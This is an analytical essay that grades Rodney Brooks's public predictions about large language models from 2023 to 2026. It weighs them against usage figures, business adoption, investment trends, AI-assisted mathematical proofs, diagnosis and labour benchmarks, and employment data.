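# Rodney Brooks's predictions about large language models in his annual scorecards, 2023 to 2026

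## How the scorecard works, and the 2018 predictions that language models decided

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who grades his own technology predictions in public. On 1 January 2018, he posted three tables of dated forecasts on his blog, covering self-driving cars, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), and human spaceflight. He has reviewed them every 1 January since 2019 in a post called the Predictions Scorecard, and he promised to continue until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. None of the 2018 tables mentions large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but LLMs settled several of the AI predictions. Since January 2023, Brooks has also used the scorecard to make new predictions about LLMs.

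Brooks has long experience in AI and some commercial interests in the field. He became a graduate student in AI in January 1976 and wrote a master's thesis on machine learning the next year. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogs about technology and business, he was on the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1984, directed its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003, and was then founding director of the larger laboratory that replaced it until 2007. His companies include iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Robust.AI, whose mobile robots work in warehouses and factories. In July 2026 Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, still described Robust.AI as "my own company". That gives him a commercial stake in what investors and customers believe about rival robots, and perhaps a looser one in how much capital LLMs absorb.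 Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, acknowledged that he might be biased, answering "Probably not" to his own question of whether anyone could be unbiased after 45 years in universities and industry.

### The rules

Brooks dates his predictions with three labels. NET followed by a year means "no earlier than" that year, BY means by that year, and NIML means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date.

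As the years pass, Brooks colours the dates green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic. A BY 2018 date turns green if the event happened by the end of 2018 and blue if it did not. A NET 2021 date turns green once 2021 arrives without the event, and red if the event came sooner. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) explains the scheme most fully. At that point, 14 predictions were green and one was red.

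A NET prediction goes green even if the event never happens, and about half of the AI rows have a NET date but no closing date. Brooks knows this, and uses a paler blue for NET dates that went green but later looked far too hopeful. He expects to check off his two remaining Mars predictions in the 2030s as "not wrong". Still, a NET date is an easy way to be right for someone trying to lower other people's expectations, so the rows with a closing date test his judgment better.

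In January 2025 Brooks (2025) added a grade called "hemming and hawing". It applies when something seems to have arrived earlier than he predicted but falls short of what people had promised. His usual example is the robot taxi that appears to drive itself while remote staff help it out of trouble. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets him claim accuracy where a casual observer would mark him wrong, and he alone decides what the original promise was.

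Brooks says he has never altered the wording or dates of the 2018 tables, but one date differs. The original post has NET 2022 for a first, restricted driverless taxi service in a big American city, and the later tables have NET 2021. Either date would have been coloured green, because in January 2022 he judged that no such service yet existed in any meaningful way. He retired the long tables in July 2026, after colouring seven more dates ahead of time, and will now take up each remaining prediction when its year comes.

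Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had already come. If no one had demonstrated it in a laboratory, he put it a long, long way off. If only prototypes existed, he still put it a long way off. If versions of it were already in use at scale and only gradual improvement remained, he thought it might come before too long, provided that people wanted it.

### How an LLM writes, and four ways to misjudge it

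An LLM is a neural network, which is made of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Brooks puts the number of weights in the hundreds of billions. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). The software picks one of the most likely tokens, with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. Only a limited stretch of text, called the context window, can influence each choice. Brooks calls it the token buffer.

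In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes from this procedure that an LLM produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is accurate. He calls fluent but false output "confabulation" rather than the more common "hallucination". His account fits the first stage of training best. Developers then train the model further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, which makes useful and correct replies more likely, though the model still writes one token at a time.

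In 2017 Brooks published a list of seven "deadly sins" of predicting the future of AI, and in January 2025 he blamed four of them for the excitement about LLMs and humanoid robots. The first, performance versus competence, is inferring broad ability from success at one task, which works fairly well for people but badly for machines. The second is magic, in which people who cannot explain how a technology works do not know its limits and so imagine it has none. The third, exponentialism, is assuming without good grounds that a process will improve at the steady doubling pace of computer chips. The fourth, speed of deployment, is believing that new technology spreads much faster than it does.

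Brooks has caught himself making the last of these mistakes. In 2018 he admitted that, by his own rules of thumb, IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, should have been in universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, its share ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic.

### The "next big thing"

The fifth row of the AI table reads: "Emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning." Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, the approach that had dominated AI since 2012. Brooks dated the row NET 2023 and BY 2027. He commented beside it that someone was already working on the idea, that papers about it existed, and that many candidates would claim the title before 2023 but none would succeed. He was extrapolating from the history of the field, which had always had a next big thing. By his count,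 neural networks had already been it three times.

In his January 2021 post, Brooks saw no real candidates. He also ranted at length about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. He compared it to a ouija board and thought its ramblings would keep it out of "any serious product".

A year later, Brooks listed some candidates: transformers, the network design on which modern LLMs run; foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to particular uses; and unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. All of them looked to him like derivatives of deep learning. If nothing else turned up, he wrote, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade on this prediction".

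In January 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for a month, Brooks looked instead to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols that stand for things in the world. A journal devoted to it had just appeared, and researchers across the field seemed to him to be converging on the idea. He suggested that one might class ChatGPT as an example of it. In a bracketed aside, he said he expected neuro-symbolic AI to bring some short-term progress but doubted that the approach would last.

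Brooks (2024) claimed victory in January 2024. He wrote that it had been clear by March 2023 that LLMs were the next big thing, and that the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, dated from 2017. He admitted he had been lucky on both points.

But LLMs are a form of deep learning. A transformer is a neural network with many layers, and developers train it with backpropagation, the same basic algorithm behind the image-recognition successes of 2012. Brooks does not dispute this. In August 2026, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks 2026) traced a single line of research from the first mathematical neurons of 1943, through the deep networks of 2012, to LLMs a decade later. He should therefore have given himself a bad grade by the standard he had set in January 2022, but he did not return to that standard when he claimed victory.

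Brooks gave a better defence than the one he used in his scorecard, in the comments under the original post. A reader named Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks replied that he meant only that the hype around it would burst and that AI would acquire a new "poster child", which applicants to the top graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. On this reading the prediction was about attention and fashion, and LLMs fulfilled it about as completely as anything could. The explanation deserves some weight because he gave it when he made the prediction.

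Even so, "partly right" seems a fairer grade for the whole prediction than victory. The date was good. Brooks's claim that papers already existed was probably safe, since by his own account research ideas take a long time to mature. His remark about early candidates was wrong, because transformers and foundation models were already contenders before 2023, he had listed them himself, and they did succeed. "Beyond deep learning" is also false if taken literally.

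In January 2026 Brooks asked himself whether he had seen LLMs coming, and answered "No and yes." He had said that something big would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper was already out, but he had no idea that it would be LLMs. He explained that he had been forecasting how fast research, hype and deployment move, not what anyone would invent. He could have given a firmer "no", because he had examined GPT-3 in January 2021 and dismissed it, less than two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a descendant of that model.

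Brooks made another forecast in the 2018 post, outside the tables, so it has no colour. He wrote that progress in AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". That still describes robots reasonably well, but not LLMs, since the same model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

Brooks also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories "that the era of Deep Learning is over". In January 2021 he counted this prediction as met, mainly because of an article in *The Economist* about AI's limitations and its failure to live up to the hype. That article is weaker evidence than the prediction called for. Even if the prediction was met, it was about what journalists would write, and any journalist who announced the end of deep learning in 2020 would soon have been badly wrong.

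### The conversational agent

Brooks also predicted a conversational agent that "carries long term context, and does not easily fall into recognizable and repeated patterns". He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. The second date has no NET or BY before it, so it is unclear exactly what would count as a miss. He expected products to follow the demonstration quickly because millions of homes already had a smart speaker from Google or Amazon.

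In January 2023 Brooks noted that nobody seemed to have connected ChatGPT or similar models to speech, and that the text versions had shown no grasp of a relationship with one person over time. A year later he called the prediction half fulfilled. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and in his view it did not fall into recognizable patterns, but it had no updatable memory apart from its token buffer. "Long term context may be long term in coming," he wrote. He left that note unchanged in January 2025, and in January 2026 he concluded, "I was too optimistic." He wrote that an LLM would need some mechanism beyond the token buffer, a kind of episodic memory, and probably continuous updating of the model itself. Work was under way, he said, but it had some distance to go before an agent could talk as though it understood "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

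By then the large chatbots had a form of memory. OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it extended the feature so that replies could draw on a user's past conversations. Anthropic introduced memory for its chatbot Claude in the autumn of 2025. In the basic technique, software outside the model stores details from earlier chats and adds the relevant ones to the token buffer when a new chat begins, without changing the model's weights.

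Whether Brooks marked himself too harshly therefore depends on whether he is judged by his 2018 wording or by the description he wrote in 2026. The 2018 row requires only that the agent carry long-term context. A product that can use in October what its user mentioned in May does that, at least in a limited sense, and it reached the public in the year he had named. On that wording he could have claimed at least a partial success, but he chose not to. The product clearly fails the much more demanding 2026 description, because retrieving notes is far from continuous learning, and storing facts about someone is not the same as following the course of that person's life.

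Brooks may have been too generous in conceding the other half of the prediction in January 2024. He didn't describe any test, and regular users soon learn to recognize the stock phrases and sentence structures that chatbots repeat.

### The Turing test

In the last of these rows, Brooks predicted that, no earlier than 2022, the press and researchers would "generally mature beyond" two yardsticks for progress, adding "I wish, I really wish." One was the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human. The other was Isaac Asimov's three laws, the rules of conduct for robots in his science fiction. In January 2022 Brooks thought the change was imminent but wondered whether he was guilty of confirmation bias. A year later he observed that the Turing test was missing from the excited coverage of ChatGPT, whose performance went well past the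 old comparisons. In January 2024 he cited a story in *Nature* about the test's absence from the press and declared the prediction fulfilled.

Brooks is probably right that LLMs made the test less interesting, since machines that chat fluently had become everyday products. But the evidence is thin, consisting of his impression of the newspapers and one article. His notes for 2023 and 2024 also omit Asimov's laws, which were half of the prediction.

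## January 2023 and January 2024: a niche, fading novelty and a possible AI winter

Near the end of his January 2023 scorecard, Brooks added five predictions that were not in the 2018 tables, including that the metaverse would go nowhere and that existing cryptocurrencies would lose their remaining value. The fourth was that LLMs "may find a niche" but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems, a claim he returned to two years later. He also predicted that their "novelty will wear off as people try to build real scalable systems" and find it very difficult to deliver on the hype.

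In that last prediction, Brooks expected people to lose interest because the systems they built disappointed them, not because the technology had become ordinary, as the telephone did.

Brooks explained that he had left out time lines because these were mostly predictions that things would not happen "the way the zeitgeist suggests". The LLM prediction therefore can't fail on a particular day, and he has no date to colour. He left it off his July 2026 list of what he would go on tracking, although he will keep discussing LLMs every January until 2037 under a newer prediction. The fairest available test is whether, in almost four years, the world has moved towards or away from what he described.

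His other comments on ChatGPT were brief. "Calm down people," he wrote, arguing that neither super-powerful AI nor an AI-caused end of the world was imminent. He summed up the year in AI as lots of froth and not much reliable new technology in use. He thought people were again mistaking a demonstration for a sign that everything had changed.

His best analogy for ChatGPT was a "dream generator". Dreams are sometimes insightful, sometimes nonsensical and sometimes nightmares, and nobody should base a life on them without questioning them. The analogy fits the early chatbot in that users could not know in advance whether an answer would be good or bad. It works less well as a guide to what people could do with the technology, such as asking for software, running it, and sending it back with the error message.

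One reader who commented on the post had tried to stump ChatGPT with common-sense problems, such as getting a ring out of a storm drain with string and a sheaf of papers held together by a paper clip. ChatGPT succeeded more often than the reader expected. Brooks replied in March that he now felt he knew enough to write about such models, which suggests that he knew fairly little about ChatGPT when he made his January prediction.

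*What Will Transformers Transform?*, the longer post Brooks wrote after OpenAI released GPT-4, was much more generous than his earlier "may find a niche" prediction. He still advised people to calm down, but he predicted "valuable tools", along with a lot of damaging misuse. He had heard OpenAI's Greg Brockman describe asking an early model which code libraries to use for a project. The answers only had to be close enough to get a competent programmer started. Brooks concluded that unreliable advice was better than none if a smart person was checking it, and he expected every successful use to have a person somewhere in the loop. He also predicted that by 2030 people would build surprising things that nobody had yet conceived.

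In the same post, Brooks asked, without settling the question, whether he was making a mistake himself. If this was hype cycle number n, he would have been right to discount the previous n−1, but perhaps he was now "just pattern matching".

### Users

Surveys help separate people who have tried a chatbot from people who depend on one. The Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, and 34% by early 2025. Gallup asks American employees about their use of AI at work, which includes tools other than LLMs. In 2023, 21% used it at least a few times a year. By late 2025 nearly half did, but only 12% used it every day, so most users were occasional ones. But daily use had roughly tripled from 4% in a year and a half, which is hard to reconcile with a fading novelty.

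OpenAI's counts are much larger because they cover the whole world and include private use as well as work. 문 (2026) reports in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year after its launch, 200 million in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users. Facebook took about eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

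ChatGPT's growth did slow, from a gain of about 43 million weekly users a month between August 2024 and October 2025 to about half that over the following nine months. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported that the company had meant to reach a billion by the end of 2025. 문 attributed the slowdown to competition from Google and Anthropic. If users were switching to those companies' chatbots, the slowdown does not show that they were getting bored with chatbots, as a sceptic might think.

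Weekly user counts are a poor measure of how much people rely on ChatGPT, since asking one idle question is enough to be counted. More useful OpenAI figures, reported in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), show that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. These figures probably overstate the growth, since they may exclude people who gave up within six months. Still, people who stay tend to find more uses for ChatGPT, whereas Brooks's prediction implied the opposite.

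The prediction "may find a niche" was therefore wrong in any ordinary sense of "niche", because a billion people use the product for a growing range of tasks, even if many of those tasks are trivial. The best defence of the prediction is that LLMs have one outstanding use, programming, and many casual ones. Brooks came close to this argument in January 2026, when he acknowledged that coding assistants had made real progress and called programming a "high impact, but narrow use field".

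The prediction that LLMs would be a fading novelty was also mostly wrong. Chatbots did lose their novelty, but that was because people got used to them, and disappointment seems to have played little part.

### Building real systems

Brooks had a stronger case about "real scalable systems". Rebuilding an insurer's claims department around a chatbot is much harder than asking one to tidy up an email, because the system has to work with old software, satisfy regulators and be right nearly all the time.

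Official figures for business use of AI are far more modest than the user counts. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and in August 2025, 9.7% did. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and by the end of 2025, three years after the launch of ChatGPT, between a sixth and a fifth of firms said yes. Most American firms are small, so these percentages understate how much of the economy uses AI. OpenAI's claim of more than two million business customers worldwide, which TechWeb also reported, is consistent with these percentages because there are many millions of businesses.

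*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally et al., 2025), by a group linked to MIT, is the best-known evidence of failure in generative AI projects. It concluded that 95% of organizations were getting no measurable return from their projects, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion. The study drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of some 300 publicly disclosed projects. Taken alone, its finding would strongly support Brooks's prediction.

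The details are less damning. The researchers found that 60% of organizations had looked into an AI system built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The 5% is a share of all organizations, including the many that never tried such a system. About a quarter of those that ran a pilot reached production, which is not a terrible rate for new business software. Employees at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, often without official approval. So the large official projects were struggling while staff had already found uses for ordinary chatbots. The sample was small, and the fieldwork dates from the first half of 2025, before much of the progress in coding assistants that Brooks acknowledged.

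Customers have spent much more since then. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A twelvefold rise in a year is difficult to explain if most buyers found that nothing they built worked, though some of it may be experimental spending that customers will later cut.

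AI has not yet had a large effect on the economy. Jason Furman (November 2026), an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Brooks, because those who expected LLMs to transform office work within two or three years were promising productivity gains above all.

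In August 2026 Brooks explained the delay by arguing that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread at scale, even though an extra copy costs nothing to make. His example was the Unix operating system, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. A free version, Linux, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Linux now runs on billions of phones. Some firms wait to see how a new product works out for others, and some don't want to change how they do things. He thinks reshaping a whole economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

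This is a good argument against the hype, but it also makes the January 2023 prediction harder to defend. If useful software normally takes two decades to spread through business, then low business use and small productivity gains after four years are as consistent with a great success as with a niche product. Individuals also took up large language models in less than 20 years.

Whether builders found it "very difficult to deliver on the hype" also depends on whose hype is meant. They have not delivered the mass automation that some promised, so Brooks was right about that, but by late 2026 they had largely succeeded in the more modest aim of selling working products to very large numbers of people and companies. He deserves partial credit, more for 2023 to 2025 than for 2026.

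### Peak hype and the winter

By January 2024, Brooks was paying more attention to the excitement around LLMs and saw "initial signs that perhaps LLMs have already passed peak hype". He cited an essay by the writer Cory Doctorow about what would remain once the LLM bubble burst. Doctorow thought the dot-com crash of 2000 had left plenty of useful things behind, while the cryptocurrency crash had left very little besides fraud, and he was rather pessimistic about LLMs. Brooks added that lawsuits over the text used to train the models were getting serious.

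He ended the post by telling readers to get their thick coats. "There may be yet another AI winter," he wrote, and perhaps a wider tech winter, "just around the corner." An AI winter is a period when funding for the field and interest in it collapse after disappointed expectations. He hedged the warning with "may" and "perhaps", but closed by saying without qualification that it was going to be cold.

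Not all press coverage kept Brooks's hedges. Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, kept the "may" when quoting his warning of an AI winter, and told readers of the *Los Angeles Times* that Brooks's predictions had held up very well. IFLScience turned the possibility into a forecast for a specific year in *The AI Winter Is Coming In 2024, A Top Scientist Predicts* (2024). Brooks had given no year, so missing 2024 should not count against him, though his advice to buy a coat "now" suggests he meant soon.

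He could have cited some supporting evidence at the time. According to Stanford University's annual AI Index, private investment in AI worldwide fell in both 2022 and 2023. But investment in generative AI, which includes LLMs, rose about eightfold in 2023.

The totals also rose after that. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted about $114 billion for AI companies in 2024 and more than $200 billion in 2025. A single $40 billion round for OpenAI made up a sizeable part of the 2025 total, so the boom depended on fairly few investors. Spending on data centres was also heavy. A contributor to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* described huge projects from the United Arab Emirates to South Korea and expected more, but doubted that investment could continue at that rate indefinitely.

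Brooks's later posts count against his peak-hype remark. In his January 2025 scorecard he wrote that there was "incredible hype" for LLMs "right now". In August 2026 he named humanoid robots and the replacement of white-collar workers by LLMs as the two biggest concentrations of hype in the world. He noticed that advertisements for "AI agents", which are LLMs that carry out tasks by using other software, had covered San Francisco's buses in about a year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at least as sceptical of LLMs as Brooks, put the peak of the bubble in 2025. Although he hedged with "perhaps", Brooks placed the peak at least a year too early, and probably more than two.

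The warning of an AI winter is harder to grade because Brooks said only that one "may" happen, without saying how likely it was. The lack of a winter in the years that followed hardly counts against him if he meant a one-in-five chance, but he was wrong if he thought a winter more likely than not. This sort of warning should come with a probability or at least a date, as most of his 2018 predictions did.

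Investors did become more wary of AI in the autumn of 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) described investors worrying about how companies would finance AI spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (Xinhua, December 2026) reported that the index fell again on 4 December, to 24,187.

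It would be a mistake to count this sell-off as the winter Brooks described. The Nasdaq ended 2023 at about 15,000, so even after the sell-off it was some 60% higher than when he gave his warning. The fall also came almost three years after he warned of a winter just around the corner. Technology shares fall sharply every few years, so a warning like that will always come true eventually if it is given that long.

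More importantly, share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and the earlier AI winters involved much more than a change in expectations. After the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of AI research for the British government in 1973, public funding for the field largely ended there. In the late 1980s, companies abandoned expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed. In both cases funding stayed low for years, and many researchers stopped calling their work AI.

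A new winter should look similar. Investment in AI companies would fall by half or more and stay down for at least two years. Enough customers would cancel that suppliers' revenue would shrink, not just grow more slowly, and leading laboratories would close or stop training large models because nobody would pay for them. A bad quarter on the stock market could come before such a decline, but could just as easily be followed by little change. At the time of the November sell-off, revenue was still rising steeply, according to the latest figures.

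A more worrying version of the argument rests on the suppliers' finances. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter that its revenue reached $17 billion. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitments only make sense if sales keep growing very fast, and Fortune reported that quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed to 47%, from 144% a quarter earlier. OpenAI was reportedly considering delaying its stock market listing until 2027. If growth stalled, the companies building data centres in reliance on these commitments would also be in trouble.

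The operating loss is less alarming than the commitments. It was about 3% of revenue and followed a quarter with an operating profit, and the company blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that rents computers at a bad price because it needs them quickly probably has enough customers. According to 문, OpenAI hesitated because of a forecast that the market might value it at less than $1 trillion, which is a different kind of problem from those AI companies had in 1988.

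The spending commitments remain a serious risk, and a financial crash in AI is quite possible. It would probably resemble the dot-com crash more than the earlier AI winters, since investors would lose a lot of money on products that people kept using.

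## January 2025: no profession about to be replaced, and doubts about more training

In January 2025 Brooks listed things that "we are not on the verge of". Four of them concern LLMs: replacing people in white-collar jobs, eliminating coding as a job, revolutionizing medicine and the role of doctors, and replacing scientists with AI programs. The others concern manual work and driving. He said people's tasks might shift, "but the jobs are not going away".

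A model can take over one task in a job without replacing the worker. Programmers write code, but they also find out what a customer wants and take responsibility when the code breaks. Jobs can still disappear if three people with good software can do what used to take five, even though no model can do a whole job.

The list is about jobs, but in the same post Brooks also made claims about what LLMs can do. He mocked as magical thinking the beliefs that an LLM can diagnose diseases like a doctor, teach as well as a human teacher and program as well as a human programmer. His claims about ability have turned out to be much less accurate than the list.

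He put no dates on the list, so a fair grade depends on how long "on the verge" can last. He warned readers about forecasts of LLMs taking jobs "en masse, in the next couple of years", which suggests he had a short period in mind. He wrote that humanoid robots would not take jobs "anytime soon" and explained that he meant not for decades, but he didn't say the same of LLMs. By his own rule that software takes 20 years or more to spread, the list would hold until the 2040s, but that is far too long for "on the verge". Five years seems about right, because employers need some time to react to a new technology. The list therefore can't get a final grade until January 2030, and the evidence so far covers less than two years.

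Brooks argued mainly from history. People declared it was all over for humans when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. After another IBM program, Watson, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company talked of offering doctors an assistant in as little as 18 months. Doctors and health executives asked Brooks what would become of medicine, and he correctly reassured them it would stay much the same. He thought commentators now went along with the hype out of "Fear Of Being A Wimpy Techno-Pessimist And Looking Stupid Later".

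This history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasters, but it gives little evidence of what LLMs can do, because Watson and Deep Blue worked quite differently. Brooks expected readers to object that this time was different, and he replied with a joke about selling them a Second Coming.

Brooks began his technical argument by repeating his complaint that nobody can trust a system that picks likely next words. He also described LLMs as "essentially looking up the question in the weights", perhaps merging similar questions and the answers people had already written. If LLMs did only this, they should do badly on questions that nobody has answered.

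### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics is an especially good test of that idea, because an open problem has no answer to look up and experts can check a proof. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n¹⁺ᵟ such pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

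OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem, which was one of a collection of Erdős's questions the company was using as a test. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, in which Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". The model couldn't have found the answer in its training data, since most experts believed the opposite.

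It did use existing tools from algebraic number theory. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quoted OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Several of the experts also thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights. These are reasonable limits on the claim, but human mathematicians also write many good papers by applying known tools where nobody had thought to use them.

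In October, AI refuted a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The 3-SAT problem asks whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. The 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's algorithm, which also counts the solutions. Anthropic included a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

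Nobody will use OpenAI's algorithm in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the algorithm's faster version tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with almost 40,000 digits. The claimed refutation matters because many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed ETH.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed but improved a known bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released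 a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Volunteers used two separate programs to confirm that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis. They also ran several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, on the file.

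This largely answers Brooks's argument about trust, at least for mathematics. An unreliable writer can still produce a reliable proof if something else checks every line. Few professions have a checker that good, so his argument is stronger elsewhere.

Human involvement in these results varied widely. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The unit distance result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof, which shows what an expert and a model can do together.

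### Diagnosis and paid work

In medicine, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) directly tested the belief Brooks had mocked. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians were right 36% of the time, even with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

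The hard cases make the system look somewhat better than it is, because a generalist would normally call in a specialist for them. The emergency cases are stronger evidence. But simulated patients don't withhold embarrassing details or get worse in the waiting room, and diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. Brooks was wrong to treat diagnosis by LLM as a fantasy. Whether medicine is on the verge of a revolution also depends on hospitals, regulators and insurers, which the study did not test.

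The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whole pieces of paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents the briefs and files from 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. People then judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

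The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is huge, and it shows that the first figure was no reason to think freelancers were safe for a decade. But the best model still failed most of the projects. Freelance projects with a fixed brief are also easier to hand over than a permanent job, where much of the work is deciding what to do next.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested that kind of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas,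 stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

This is the best evidence for Brooks's view about the models' ability. It comes from a single small organization with demanding standards, and work that scores 82% may be worth a lot to an employer who pays very little for it. Still, benchmark scores had not shown the 17-point gap between two leading models, which is the sort of problem Brooks meant when he warned against inferring competence from performance.

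### Jobs

Radiology was Brooks's favourite example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main architects of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years. Brooks replied in 2025 that "we need more radiologists than ever", and that radiologists use the new tools but also reason about the causes of what they see. Hiring and pay figures support him. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025, reported that American residency programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year. Radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015. Mousa also cited a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images.

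The evidence is less one-sided for software. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could fix 49% of the real software faults in a standard test, and about a year later that Claude Opus 4.5 could fix 80.9%. LLMs now clearly write code well, as Brooks accepts.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for AI's effect on employment in the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. They estimated that young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for how well each firm was doing.

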